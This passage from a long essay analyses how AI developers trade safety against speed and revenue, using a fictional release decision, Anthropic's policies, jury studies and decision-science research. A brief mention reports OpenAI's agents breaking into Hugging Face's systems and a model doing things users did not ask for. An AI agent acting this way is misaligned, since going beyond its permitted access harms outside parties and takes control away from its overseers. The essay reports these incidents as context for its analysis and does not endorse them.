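He reports overall estimates between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade, which would follow if there were about ten such groups. Readers can see what produces the result and challenge each part of it. Mowshowitz thinks the first range is rather low if the groups include large nations, and the third far too low, especially for accidental release, given the history of such accidents. He asks how much the odds in the second range depend on help from AI and how many attempts each group can make. He adds that using the top of a range may not be cautious if the whole model might be wrong.

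Anthropic also notes in the report that a 1% yearly chance of an event like Covid-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage, and it thinks a new weapon could do at least ten times as much harm as Covid-19. If the expected damage in the first case is $100 billion a year, a cautious reading, then an event like Covid-19 costs $10 trillion and the new weapon $100 trillion. At 1 in 50 per decade, or 0.2% a year, the weapon's expected damage is $200 billion a year. At 1 in 20,000 per decade, it is $500 million a year.

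To use these figures in a decision, the developer would need to know how much its own model adds to the risk. If a model raised the chance of such an event by a tenth, its share of the expected damage would be $20 billion a year at the high end and $50 million at the low end. The larger figure would justify very expensive safeguards, but the smaller one would not justify the cost of option B's two-month delay. Anthropic's overall rating for biological risk is "low, but not negligible", which could describe either figure.

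Executives' personal forecasts of catastrophe are also one-sided. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has gone as high as 20%. In the same article, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gives no number but calls the underlying risk "actually pretty high". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes someone describing such figures as a "gut feeling".

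Amodei's 25% doesn't contradict his company's rating of "low". The rating covers risks from Anthropic's present models, and the 25% appears to cover the future of AI in general. Neither figure helps much with a particular release, because the decision depends on how much each option changes the probability. At the fictional executives' rate of 12.5 months of lead per percentage point, a delay that removed one point from the 25% would be worth more than a year. A delay that removed a hundredth of a point would be worth less than four days. (That rate was for a $50 billion incident, and they would presumably give up more time to prevent something worse.)

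### A statement that benefits exceed risks

In a risk-benefit determination, a developer states whether the benefits of its systems justify their risks. In a February report, Anthropic wrote that its development and deployment of AI so far passed a "societal cost-benefit test" because this work enabled it to pursue various activities that could do good. The determination takes up two sentences near the end of the report.

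The activities fall under three headings. Anthropic can put extra effort into especially beneficial uses, such as medicine and education. It can make safety practices cheap enough for other developers to copy, which it thinks requires testing them inside a competitive company. And it can inform governments and the public about AI more credibly than an outsider could. Its examples include methods for training safer models, which others now use widely, and support for a California law on frontier AI.

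Anthropic gives numbers for some benefits, such as discounts of 70% to 75% for non-profit organisations and the more than 10,000 scientists who used its research connectors in 28 days. But it doesn't convert these benefits into a unit that a reader could compare with a probability of catastrophe. For risks, it acknowledges in a footnote that it sometimes roughly estimates expected damage when deciding which threats to study.

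Anthropic also describes a harm it finds "inherently difficult to quantify or analyze". By developing powerful models, it may help other developers build similar ones sooner, with weaker safeguards. They can copy its methods, train on its models' answers or raise more money after seeing what is possible. That leaves less time for safety research and regulation, but speeding up development might also preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states. Anthropic is unsure whether the net effect is good or bad. If the effect is large, it could outweigh everything else in the determination.

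The August list of benefits is longer. According to Mowshowitz, it includes the restricted release of a powerful model, Mythos Preview; Anthropic's refusal to support certain kinds of surveillance and autonomous weapons; work on model welfare and labour-market disruption; and support for several safety laws. Anthropic again concludes that continuing to develop AI passes a cost-benefit test. Mowshowitz finds some merit in these claims but notes that the company can't be objective about them. He thinks the answer depends heavily on how Anthropic behaves in future, because the point of gaining a strong position is to use it later.

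Anthropic has a reasonable defence for discussing benefits only briefly. It wrote in February that its current risks were low and that it might discuss benefits in more detail if the risks rose. Under the CIOMS guidance on medicines, quantitative analysis is likewise unnecessary when benefits clearly outweigh risks. The defence works only if the risks are low, so it depends on the ratings in words.

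Even with better measurement of the benefits, Anthropic's list couldn't show whether delaying one model by two months would be worthwhile. The list concerns what the world would lose if Anthropic stopped being a frontier company, and a two-month delay would probably not cause that.

In the fictional case, suppose the release would be worth $3 billion to society under any of the four options. Option A's expected harm is $1 billion, so its benefits exceed its risks. The same is true of the other options, since the highest total, D's, is $1.4 billion in harm, cost and lost lead. But C is $233 million better than A, so a developer could truthfully publish that A's benefits exceed its risks while choosing the wrong option.

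### Comparisons with rivals

Anthropic's policy sets extra requirements for justifying a decision by marginal risk, the argument that others would pose the danger anyway. They apply if Anthropic relies partly on this argument to go ahead and finds that systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry. Anthropic must then describe how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors, and what part the comparison played in its decision. It must also set out the benefits of continuing and explain what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major part in the decision, Anthropic also needs approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

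These rules make the argument visible but don't limit how much risk it can justify, and Anthropic decides whether the industry's risk is high enough to trigger them. The term "absolute risk" also has two meanings. In the policy, it is the risk of a threat that remains after Anthropic's own safeguards. In the February report, it is the risk if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's, which could be much larger because it covers the whole industry.

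OpenAI's 2025 framework says it may lower its own requirements in an area if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has developed or released a system with High or Critical abilities there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also conclude that the change does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. An outsider could check whether OpenAI had acknowledged the change, and perhaps whether its safeguards were still more protective, if it shared enough information.

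Developers need a number to apply the condition about overall risk. In the earlier example with a rival's model, dropping option B's extra safeguards adds 0.2 percentage points to the world's risk, or $100 million in expected harm. Executives might disagree about whether that increase is meaningful or is negligible compared with the harm the rival's model could already cause.

Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that its adoption of its own safety protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. A safeguard that only one company uses may protect few people, but a company that waits for its rivals to act gives them a reason to wait as well.

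### Speed as a means to safety

Developers can also avoid putting a number on the trade-off between safety and speed by arguing that the trade-off is small. Anthropic makes a limited version of this argument when it says that some of its work to reduce risk depends on its being a competitive frontier company. On this view, a careful developer reduces risk more if it is also fast.

In the part of its policy on safety goals, Anthropic acknowledges that safety work can require sacrifices and conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities". The argument is that a developer can gain influence now and use it for safety later. Outsiders can test this only by seeing whether the developer ever gives up some of its lead.

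An appendix to the policy sets out when Anthropic would delay development and deployment. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or until it loses its significant lead. If competitors with such models have strong safeguards, it will delay until its own are at least as good. But if a competitor merely adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay.

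The first commitment comes closest, among these documents, to specifying how much lead a developer would give up for safety. A developer that followed it would delay freely while it was well ahead, then stop once a rival caught up. With a five-month lead, it would accept a four-month delay. If the safety work needed eight months, the commitment would end some time before the fifth month, even if most of the risk remained. The fictional executives value every month of lead equally, so they would instead consider how much risk the remaining months could remove.

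The commitment applies only after a model crosses the threshold. Before then, the policy says only that Anthropic would strongly consider a pause to make its models safer. The commitment also depends on Anthropic's judgement of its rivals, and the company warns that it will often lack the information to be sure of that judgement.

### What delays reveal

Developers' actions provide a different kind of evidence, because a delay requires them to give something up. The public often knows how long a delay lasted, but not how much it reduced risk.

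Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining shows why both figures matter. If the delay lowered the probability of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, the company was willing to give up at least 15 months per point. If it lowered the probability by a full point, that minimum is 1.5 months per point. The fictional executives' figure of 12.5 months lies between the two, so an outsider who knows only the length of the delay can't tell whether Anthropic values safety more or less than the executives do.

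Mowshowitz mentions that OpenAI stopped training runs for two weeks in the summer, after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It is also hard to tell how much of that pause to count as a safety trade-off, because some of the time would have gone to repairs that any company would make after losing control of its own software. He notes drily that the United States did not lose to China because of the pause. That is weak evidence that a short pause does little harm, since any lost lead might take months to appear.

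People outside OpenAI can't measure how much it gave up by holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Customers dislike software that does things they didn't ask for, so an unsafe product can be hard to tell apart from a poor one, and OpenAI may have given up less revenue than the decision suggests. It still gave up the release of a finished model, and the decision deserves some credit.

A developer can also withhold a model without sacrificing anything for safety. Model 2 is somewhat more capable than anything Anthropic sells, and the company doesn't plan to release it. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it never intends to release, and that Model 2 was one of them. Mowshowitz suggests that it may be too specialised to sell, too dangerous, or too likely to help competitors. The decision is evidence of what Anthropic would give up for safety only if it withheld the model because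 of the danger.

Anthropic also uses Model 2 heavily for its own coding and research. A company that uses a model internally without releasing it loses sales but may not lose any of its lead. One analyst told Axios that Anthropic could reach AGI first if it kept working internally while others slowed down. The risk from internal use also remains. In the fictional table's terms, "not released" can therefore mean a large loss of money, no loss of lead and a smaller reduction in risk than seems likely at first.

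Mythos Preview is a clearer case, because Anthropic restricted it for a stated safety reason. *The Deferral Trap*, a piece from the University of Maryland, describes how the company published a 244-page account of the model on 7 April 2026 but withheld the model itself from the public, judging it too good at finding ways into computer systems. Anthropic gave selected technology partners access through Project Glasswing so they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. This is close to option C, release to vetted customers only.

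According to The Next Web, the programme found 10,000 critical flaws in a month. To estimate how much this reduced risk, an analyst would need to know how many of the flaws attackers would otherwise have found, how many the partners fixed in time and how much damage the rest could do. To put a number on the trade-off, the analyst would also need to know how much revenue Anthropic gave up by restricting the model.

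## Why developers decline and what to ask next

Developers have published some of their reasons for not giving a number. Anthropic has argued that fixed commitments can distort a company's judgement and that the risk depends on what rivals do. The Frontier Model Forum has said that estimates are still mostly qualitative and that deciding how much risk is acceptable requires public discussion. Outsiders can only guess at other motives, such as fear of lawsuits or a wish to hide how little the company would give up for safety. Silence isn't good evidence of the second motive, because a company that would give up a great deal might also stay silent if its lawyers were cautious. It is more useful to take each published reason at face value, check whether it justifies having no number at all, and then ask a question that the reason doesn't rule out.

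### Unreliable estimates

The fictional panel's estimates for option A range from 0.5% to 10%, and nobody can check them against past incidents. A developer that published "2%" would seem to know more than it does.

Though wide, this range rules out a risk of one in a million, at which A would be the obvious choice. It also shows when the experts' disagreement matters. Choosing C over A costs $317 million, including the lost lead. The next table shows how much harm an incident must do for C to be worth that cost, if the risks of A and C rise and fall in proportion.

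| Estimate for A | Risk removed by choosing C | Break-even harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.275 points | $115 billion |
| 1% | 0.55 points | $58 billion |
| 2% | 1.1 points | $29 billion |
| 4% | 2.2 points | $14 billion |
| 10% | 5.5 points | $5.8 billion |

Whichever expert is right, someone who expects $200 billion of harm should prefer C to A, and someone who expects $3 billion should prefer A to C. The experts' disagreement affects the choice only for estimates in between, such as the $50 billion in this case. A developer with no information couldn't use this table, but it would also have no basis for calling its risk "low".

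Using words instead of numbers hides the uncertainty without reducing it. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues found a similar problem with reports from the UN's climate panel, which defines "very unlikely" as a probability below 10%. Readers tended to interpret such phrases as less extreme than the official definitions, even when they had the definitions available. Putting the numerical range next to the phrase brought their interpretations closer to those definitions. A developer worried about false precision can likewise give a numerical range alongside a verbal estimate.

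### Commitments that bind

Anthropic used to promise to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability threshold. It dropped that promise in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its scaling policy. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, argued that the old one gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

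Karnofsky thinks some targets are useful. He credits the old policy with getting many departments to work together on making models harder to trick into giving dangerous answers, a difficult but achievable goal. But he saw no way to protect models from state-backed thieves in the time available without slowing down drastically, perhaps for years. He thinks an unachievable target distorts a company's priorities and its assessment of risk.

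Critics replied that a promise means little if a company drops it when it becomes hard to keep. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI, reports that some people lost trust in Anthropic's commitments. The old policy had an escape clause that let the company lower its safeguards if rivals weren't meeting similar standards, but many people thought the promise to pause was binding, and Anthropic didn't correct them. Williams and Freund also worry that other developers will weaken their own policies without publishing more about their risks in return.

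They still mostly agree with Karnofsky. They think Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, or kept it and used the escape clause, which would have tempted the company to argue that its models added little risk. They think it was better to drop the promise openly and explain why. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. Its six-week delay in November shows that a developer may delay without having promised to, though nobody could have worked out the delay's length from the policy.

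Karnofsky's argument is a good reason not to attach automatic consequences to an uncertain estimate, but a much weaker reason not to state an exchange rate. "We gave up $250 million and a month of lead to remove 1.1 points of risk" describes a past decision without committing the developer to anything. Karnofsky himself wants companies to get as much risk reduction as they can for each unit of commercial cost, and he opposes expensive safeguards that achieve little. Applying that standard requires deciding how much cost a given reduction justifies.

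### Dependence on rivals

If a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, a careful developer's delay may achieve little. A published exchange rate would also help rivals predict how long the developer might wait. Williams and Freund agree that this collective action problem is real.

A developer whose answer depends on what its rivals do can give two answers, such as "two months if we act alone, six if both our main rivals do the same". If it doesn't want its rivals to see these answers, it can give them to a regulator in confidence.

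Some safety measures hardly depend on what rivals do. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have committed to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, or to board approval before releasing models above a certain capability. They add that a company that blames a collective action problem should, by its own logic, push harder for regulation. Whether it does so is a fair test of that reason, though a company might support regulation in general and have sound objections to a particular bill.

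### Lawsuits and outrage

Suppose the fictional developer chooses option C and an incident happens. A lawyer for the victims could show the jury a document in which the company put the risk at 0.9% and declined to spend another $350 million to lower it. The jury would weigh that sum against the harm to the victims in the courtroom, rather than against a risk reduction of a tenth of a percentage point.

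Some experimental evidence supports this fear. Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, asked almost 500 people eligible for jury service to judge cases about car accidents. They were more likely to award punitive damages, which punish a company rather than compensate a victim, if the company had weighed the cost of a safety improvement against its benefits. Doing the analysis properly, as a government regulator would, did not protect the company. The penalty even rose when the company had placed a higher value on life, apparently because people used the company's figure as a starting point for their own. A developer could therefore do worse in court for placing a higher value on avoiding harm to others.

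Real juries have also punished companies that did such analyses. Viscusi describes a 1999 award of $4.8 billion against General Motors (GM) that arose partly from the company's analysis of fire risks and the cost of design changes. In another case, a jury awarded $250 million against Chrysler over a door latch that would have added costs of 50 cents per vehicle and $100,000 for tooling.

The experiment is limited because people answered a survey individually, whereas real jurors hear both sides and argue with one another. In later experiments, Viscusi found that the size of awards varied with how the company's analysis was presented at trial. Viscusi also found, in *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, that state judges made fewer errors about risk than jurors. Vidmar, of Duke Law School, criticises the case for legal reform that Viscusi and others built on such research.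 Multinational Monitor (1999) reported that in 1998 Exxon funded work by Viscusi on punitive damages while it was fighting a $5 billion punitive award over an oil spill. That money may have paid for other studies, but it is a reason to want independent replication.

MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, thought Viscusi's result should surprise nobody after the controversy over the Ford Pinto, a cheap compact car. In 1972 a Pinto caught fire after another car hit it from behind, killing the driver and seriously injuring a 13-year-old passenger. A jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the courts later cut to $3.5 million. In the popular version of the story, Ford had calculated that letting people burn was cheaper than spending $11 a car.

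Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, explains that Ford's memo was actually about a different danger, fires when vehicles roll over, and that Ford wrote it in anticipation of a federal safety rule. Mother Jones' *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage Associated with the Static Rollover* (1977) printed the figures. Ford valued 180 deaths at $200,000 each, 180 serious burns at $67,000 each and 2,100 burned vehicles at $700 each. By that calculation, preventing these losses was worth $49.5 million, while changing 12.5 million cars and light trucks would cost $137 million.

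The $200,000 that Ford used as the value of preventing a death was far too low. According to Viscusi, it came from typical court awards, which mainly replace the income a victim's family has lost. The US Department of Transportation now bases its value on the extra pay workers demand for riskier jobs, and by 2015 that value was $9.1 million. On Ford's other figures, the change was worth making if preventing a death was worth more than about $690,000. The department's value is well above that, even after adjusting for four decades of inflation.

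The memo shows how a precise calculation can give the wrong answer when one value is badly wrong. It doesn't show that Ford was wrong to compare costs with benefits, or whether the Pinto was safe in a rear-end collision. A break-even question might have exposed the mistake, because executives who accepted $200,000 as a line in a table might have found it harder to say that preventing a death by fire was not worth $690,000.

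Refusing to analyse risks can do harm too. GM told staff in a memo to avoid words such as "defect", "dangerous" and "safety" in their reports. For years the company failed to fix a faulty ignition switch, which it classified as a matter of customer convenience. Viscusi calculates that preventing the 13 deaths GM acknowledged would have been worth $118 million, more than the estimated $100 million cost of a recall. He suspects that fear of lawsuits helped create this culture, but says nobody has established the link. He wants the law to protect companies that carry out such analyses.

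Without that protection, a developer has good reason not to publish its exchange rate, and a court might order it to hand over one it keeps private. But declining to state a rate doesn't remove the legal risk, because a developer that rates a danger as "low, with substantial uncertainty" has already put on record that it knew about the danger.

### Values that may not be traded

Some people think it is wrong to weigh lives against money at all. In experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues, people judged a hospital administrator who could either pay for a child's liver transplant or spend the $1 million on the hospital's other needs. They thought less of him if he took a long time to decide, even if he then saved the child. When he had to choose between two children, they thought better of him if he took a long time. Tetlock calls a choice between a life and money a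 taboo trade-off, and a choice between two lives a tragic one.

An executive may refuse to answer because merely considering the question looks bad. An interviewer can sometimes present the choice as one between two harms. For example, restricting the fictional model to vetted customers keeps it from some criminals, but also from small companies that would have used it to find flaws in their own software. This is fair only if both harms are real.

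Other people refuse out of conviction. A protected value is one that its holder says may not be traded for anything else, in any amount. *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000) summarises earlier research by Baron, Mark Spranca and others, in which these values seem to concern people's actions more than the results. People who hold them may refuse to buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if the purchase would make no difference. They often say that destroying a small forest is as bad as destroying a large one.

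Philosophers have defended some refusals of this kind. Elizabeth Anderson, whom Baron and Leshner quote, objects that cost-benefit analysis ignores the possibility that some goods are of a higher kind and that people may rightly refuse to trade them for lower ones. Joseph Raz argued that two options can be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. Suppose an executive can't say whether option C or option D is better. If they were equally good, making D $1 million cheaper would make D better. If the executive still has no preference after that change, the options weren't equal.

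A sceptic would reply that the executive is simply unsure. Either way, almost anyone would accept a day's delay to remove a percentage point of risk, and almost nobody would accept ten years' delay to remove a millionth of a point. The trade-offs the executive can't compare lie between those extremes. The executive can report that range instead of a single rate, and the analyst can check whether any of the options fall inside it.

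A company that refuses absolutely also has a consistency problem. Every option in the fictional table carries some risk, so a developer that accepted no risk of killing people, whatever the benefit, could not release the model at all. Baron and Leshner warn against concluding that such refusals are insincere, because people break values they really hold and feel guilty about it. But a developer that plans to release the model has to decide which risks its principle allows.

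### Leaving it to the public

The public would bear most of the harm but has no say in the company's decisions. On this view, a company claims authority that nobody gave it when it decides for itself how much public safety is worth.

But the company's last release already implies a figure for this trade-off. A company that thinks the public should set that figure is keeping the decision for itself unless it publishes the figure so that people can object to it, or names the body whose answer it would accept, such as a regulator, a legislature or a panel of citizens.

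Members of the public may also refuse to make trade-offs. Baron and Leshner point out that if one person in a survey says a forest has infinite value, the average is infinite regardless of the other answers. If the analyst drops that answer, someone who cares a great deal has no influence on the result. It is therefore worth finding out how firm the refusal is.

### What moves a person who refuses

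Baron and Leshner tested this in a series of small experiments. In one, 63 people said whether various harms, such as causing the extinction of a fish species, could be acceptable if the benefits were great enough. The researchers then asked some of them to think of a benefit that would justify the harm. Among people who had to do this for half the harms, refusals fell from 48% to 34% on those harms and rose from 46% to 47% on the others.

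So people did not apply the lesson to harms they hadn't been asked about, and they kept most of their refusals. In another experiment, people could think of a counterexample for only 34% of the refusals researchers challenged. When they did think of one, they changed their answer 40% of the time. An interviewer who wants to challenge an executive's refusal should therefore ask about the particular decision, not about trade-offs in general.

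People were also more willing to risk a harm they had ruled out when it was less likely. In a third experiment, 49 people imagined that they were officials deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. Some said they would accept a particular harm only if there was no chance of it. Yet they approved the wheat in 43% of those cases when its benefit was certain and the harm had a one-in-10-million chance, compared with 7.5% when the chance of harm was one in ten.

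Baron and Leshner call protected values "strong opinions, weakly held". But their participants were mostly students and paid volunteers on the web, who answered hypothetical questions without an audience. An executive who has publicly declared that safety comes first would find it harder to back down. Some participants may have treated a probability of one in 10 million as zero, in which case they had not accepted a trade-off.

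An interviewer can allow for that by raising the probability in steps. The first question might be, "Would you spend $600 million to remove a one-in-10-million chance of the incident?" An executive who says no values avoiding the incident at less than $6 quadrillion, a huge but finite limit. If the answer is still no at one in 1,000, the limit falls to $600 billion, which rules out option D because D beats C only above about $683 billion.

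### Six follow-up questions

Each question below avoids at least one of the reasons for declining. The interviewer can stop as soon as the answers settle the decision.

| Question | Reason it answers | What a continued refusal shows |
|---|---|---|
| **A range.** "What is the least delay you would certainly accept to remove one point of risk, and what delay would certainly be too long?" | Estimates are unreliable; values are incomparable | The objection is not to false precision |
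| **A known risk.** "Is an incident in the first year more or less likely than rolling two sixes with two dice?" | Estimates are unreliable | The developer has no basis for calling the risk "low", or won't reveal it |
| **A break-even.** "The safer option is worth its cost if the harm is above this figure. Is it above or below?" | Estimates are unreliable; lives have no price | The developer compared the options in some other way, or not at all |
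| **A reversal.** "What test result, or what move by a rival, would have changed your decision?" | Rivals decide the outcome | Nobody has worked out how evidence would affect the decision |
| **A private answer.** "Would you write your figure down for the board or a regulator?" | Lawsuits, outrage and rivals | Publicity is not the only obstacle, though a court might still obtain the note |
| **A rule for next time.** "If the next model presents the same choice, what will you do, and who could overrule you?" | A number binds; the public should decide | The developer wants to keep complete discretion |

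People who won't say "2%" may be willing to say "less likely than rolling two sixes". The chance of rolling two sixes with two dice is 2.8%, and the chance of rolling three sixes with three dice is 0.5%, so asking them to compare a risk with each can give a rough range for their estimate.

A developer can state a rule for next time without promising to follow it. It can give the rule an expiry date and list its exceptions, which would avoid much of the trouble Karnofsky describes. If the developer later acts differently, it only has to explain what changed.

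None of these refusals shows why the executive declined. An executive who won't answer even in private may be hiding the low value they place on safety, following a lawyer's advice or unable to decide. The interviewer should record which questions the executive declined and the reason given for each, and not fill in a number for them.

### An exchange about the $29 billion

Suppose the fictional developer has chosen option C and an outside assessor asks the chief executive what a lower risk is worth to her. She replies that nobody can put a price on people's safety and that the probabilities are guesswork anyway.

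The assessor asks about a decision the developer has already made instead of asking for a price. "Choosing C over A cost you $317 million, counting the month of lead," he says. "Your panel estimates that it reduced the risk by 1.1 percentage points, so it was worthwhile if avoiding an incident is worth more than $29 billion. Is it?" She says that it obviously is, and that this is why they chose C. Her answer puts a lower limit of $29 billion on the value they place on avoiding an incident.

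He then asks why the company didn't hold the model for six months. She says that giving up so much for another tenth of a point would have been out of proportion. Her answer puts an upper limit of $683 billion on the harm the company counts. As an exchange rate, she would pay somewhere between $290 million and $6.8 billion for each percentage point. The range is wide, but it excludes a company that counts only $10 billion of the harm.

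Next he takes up her point about guesswork and asks, "If your most optimistic expert is right, A's risk is only 0.5%, and the break-even is $115 billion. Would you still have chosen C?" After some thought, she says that at 0.5% she would have released the model to everyone. Her upper limit is now $115 billion, and she has also said what evidence would have reversed her decision.

The assessor shouldn't rely too heavily on the lower limit, because she had already chosen C and almost any answer other than "yes" would have meant admitting a mistake. He asks about the next model before anyone has tested it: "If vetted access costs $300 million again and removes a full point of risk, will you choose it?" She agrees to write "yes" in a note to the board. The commitment lasts one year and doesn't apply if a rival has already released a model with the same abilities. If these conditions are met and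 the company still releases the next model to everyone, the board can ask her what changed.

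## Whether structured methods improve decisions

The fictional developer has a 99.1% chance of getting through the first year without a severe incident if it chooses option C, and a 98% chance if it chooses option A. A year without a severe incident is therefore almost no evidence that the developer chose well. By the usual statistical standards, it would take about 1,850 releases of each kind to show from incidents alone that releases like C are safer than releases like A.

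Where results are slow or rare, researchers have to judge decisions by things they can observe sooner. They can check whether people treat similar cases alike, whether they consider more and better options, whether their probabilities match how often the predicted events happen, and whether two panels working separately reach the same choice. The strongest evidence comes from fields such as hiring, where results come quickly and often, so researchers can measure them directly.

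### Formulas against unaided judgement

In 1979 the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that even crude formulas tend to predict better than experts who weigh the same facts in their heads. Some of his formulas gave every fact equal weight, as the Apgar score for newborn babies does. A doctor or midwife gives the baby 0, 1 or 2 points for each of five signs, such as heart rate and breathing, and adds up the points.

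*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) combined the results of 17 studies that compared formulas with expert judgement. The comparisons covered students and more than 2,000 workers for each method. The formulas never used information that the experts lacked, and the researchers adjusted for the fact that a formula tends to look more accurate on the data used to build it. The formulas predicted job performance more than 50% better than the experts did. Experts did worse even when they knew the job and the organisation well.

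Experts tend to predict less well than formulas mainly because they are inconsistent. An interviewer may give a lot of weight to past achievements for one candidate and very little for the next. A formula fitted to an expert's own past judgements usually predicts better than the expert because it applies the same weights every time. The expert's departures from the formula could contain useful insights, but in the earlier research that Kuncel and colleagues cite, those departures added little or nothing.

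Earlier reviews also found that people are good at gathering information and worse at combining it. This supports the division of labour in the fictional case, where experts judge each step towards an incident and the analyst multiplies their estimates.

Rating the parts separately may improve the overall judgement too. In the 1950s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman had interviewers in the Israeli army rate recruits on six traits, one at a time. By his own account, the sum of the six ratings predicted soldiers' later performance much better than the army's old interviews had. The interviewers' overall impressions, formed after rating the six traits, predicted it just as well as the sum. An executive's final judgement may therefore be useful if the executive rates the parts first.

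An employer can measure the performance of hundreds of hires a year later and find out which facts mattered, but nobody has hundreds of comparable AI releases with known harm. The fictional formula also contains weights that express what the executives want, and no outcome can prove those right or wrong. The executives can still benefit from consistency. If they would pay $833 million to remove a percentage point of risk in March, they should pay it in October too, unless they can explain what changed.

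### Longer lists of objectives and options

A formula can't account for an objective that nobody put into it. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked MBA students what mattered to them in choosing a business school, a decision they had all made recently. The 62 students who followed the instructions listed an average of 7.4 objectives. They then saw a list of 28 and ticked an average of 13.6 as relevant, including 7.6 they hadn't thought of. One in ten had missed the objective they later ranked first, and 71% had missed at least one of their top five. Executives at a technology company showed a similar pattern.

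Some of these gaps may be less serious than they look. Ticking a box is easier than thinking of an objective, and people who read a long list may come to believe they care about objectives they would never have missed.

A later experiment in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010) tested ways to get more complete lists of objectives. First, 295 MBA students listed their objectives for choosing an internship, writing down 6.4 on average. Each student then received one of six further instructions at random.

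| Instruction | Objectives added |
|---|---|
| Review your list and add any you missed | 0.55 |
| People usually list less than half of their objectives, so add any others | 2.77 |
| Same warning, and add at least three | 3.08 |
| Same warning, with four headings to consider | 3.56 |
| Same warning, and add at least six | 3.90 |
| Same warning, and add at least nine | 4.87 |

The students rated the objectives they added about as important as the original ones (7.23 against 7.28 on a nine-point scale). When simply asked to check their list, four out of five students added nothing. Most needed to be told that the list was probably incomplete before they added any objectives.

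Giving people examples at the start could make them miss more objectives. In another of the experiments, some students began with four sample objectives for choosing a business school. They later ticked an average of 10.8 objectives that they had missed, compared with 7.9 for students who had started with a blank page. Bond and colleagues suggest that the examples fixed the students' attention on those objectives. They recommend that members of a group write their own lists before any discussion. The fictional executives should therefore not begin with a slide that lists "risk, cost, lead".

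In Siebert and Keeney (2015), *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives*, decision-makers identified fewer than half of the alternatives open to them, and the ones they missed were as good on average as the ones they found. Going through their objectives one by one helped them think of more and better options. Siebert (2016), in *Can Novices Create Alternatives of the Same Quality as Experts?*, found that both experience and this kind of prompting mattered.

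Overlooking an option can be expensive. If the harm is valued at $50 billion and the value of lead is included, option C, which vets customers, is about $117 million better than B, the next best. Without that option, the developer would have lost that amount. Learning which of the five experts was right about the probability was worth only about $44 million. An hour spent looking for a fifth option might therefore be worth more than another round of estimates.

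These experiments measured the quality of lists, and most of the participants were students making personal decisions. Whether better lists lead to better decisions is harder to establish. Bond and colleagues cite research by Paul Nutt, who found that considering more criteria led to better decisions in organisations and that companies often considered too few.

A language model can produce a long list in seconds, but its length may be misleading. Simon and Siebert (2025), in *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, had GPT-4o Mini write objectives for six decisions that experts had already analysed in published papers. They scored each list from 1 to 7 on nine properties. The median was 6.25 for being understandable, but only 2.75 for completeness and 3 for avoiding double counting. Explaining the nine properties to the model in detail hardly helped. (The model was a small one, and newer models may do better.)

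Most of the lists had 20 objectives, many of which mattered only because they affected something else on the list. In one list for cybersecurity decisions, only one objective, a general one, covered the damage that incidents cause. An AI developer could make the same mistake by listing filters, test scores and response times separately and "harm" as a single item. Ralph Keeney, who had helped develop this approach to objectives, said the two lists for evacuating buildings were better than most people could write, but that nobody should base a serious analysis on either.

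### Better probabilities and agreement between panels

Weighting experts by how well they did on a test improved the combined forecast in most of the panels that Colson and Cooke re-examined, although the score they used to judge forecasts also rewarded narrow ranges. Better forecasts should help a decision-maker, but only if they are good enough to show which option is better.

The same is true of agreement between panels. Suppose a second panel estimates the risks for the fictional developer without seeing the first panel's answers, and the risks of all the options rise and fall in proportion. If one panel puts option A's risk at 1.5% and the other at 4%, they disagree widely, but C is the best choice on both estimates. If they put it at 1.0% and 1.3%, they nearly agree, but A is the best choice on the first estimate and C on the second. The developer should therefore compare the choices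 each panel's numbers support as well as the numbers themselves.

Two panels can also agree because they share a mistake. If both consist of the developer's own engineers, both may misjudge the criminals in the same way. Comparing one panel with another from outside the company would be a better test, though the outside panel would need access to the same evidence.

### The cost of saving a year of life

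Society can be inconsistent in how much it spends to save lives. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) collected economic analyses of 587 measures that could prevent early deaths in the United States, and adjusted the figures to make them easier to compare. Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost more than $10 billion for each year of life saved.

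| Type of measure | Median cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|
| Medical treatment | $19,000 |
| Reducing injuries | $48,000 |
| Controlling toxins | $2.8 million |
| All measures | $42,000 |

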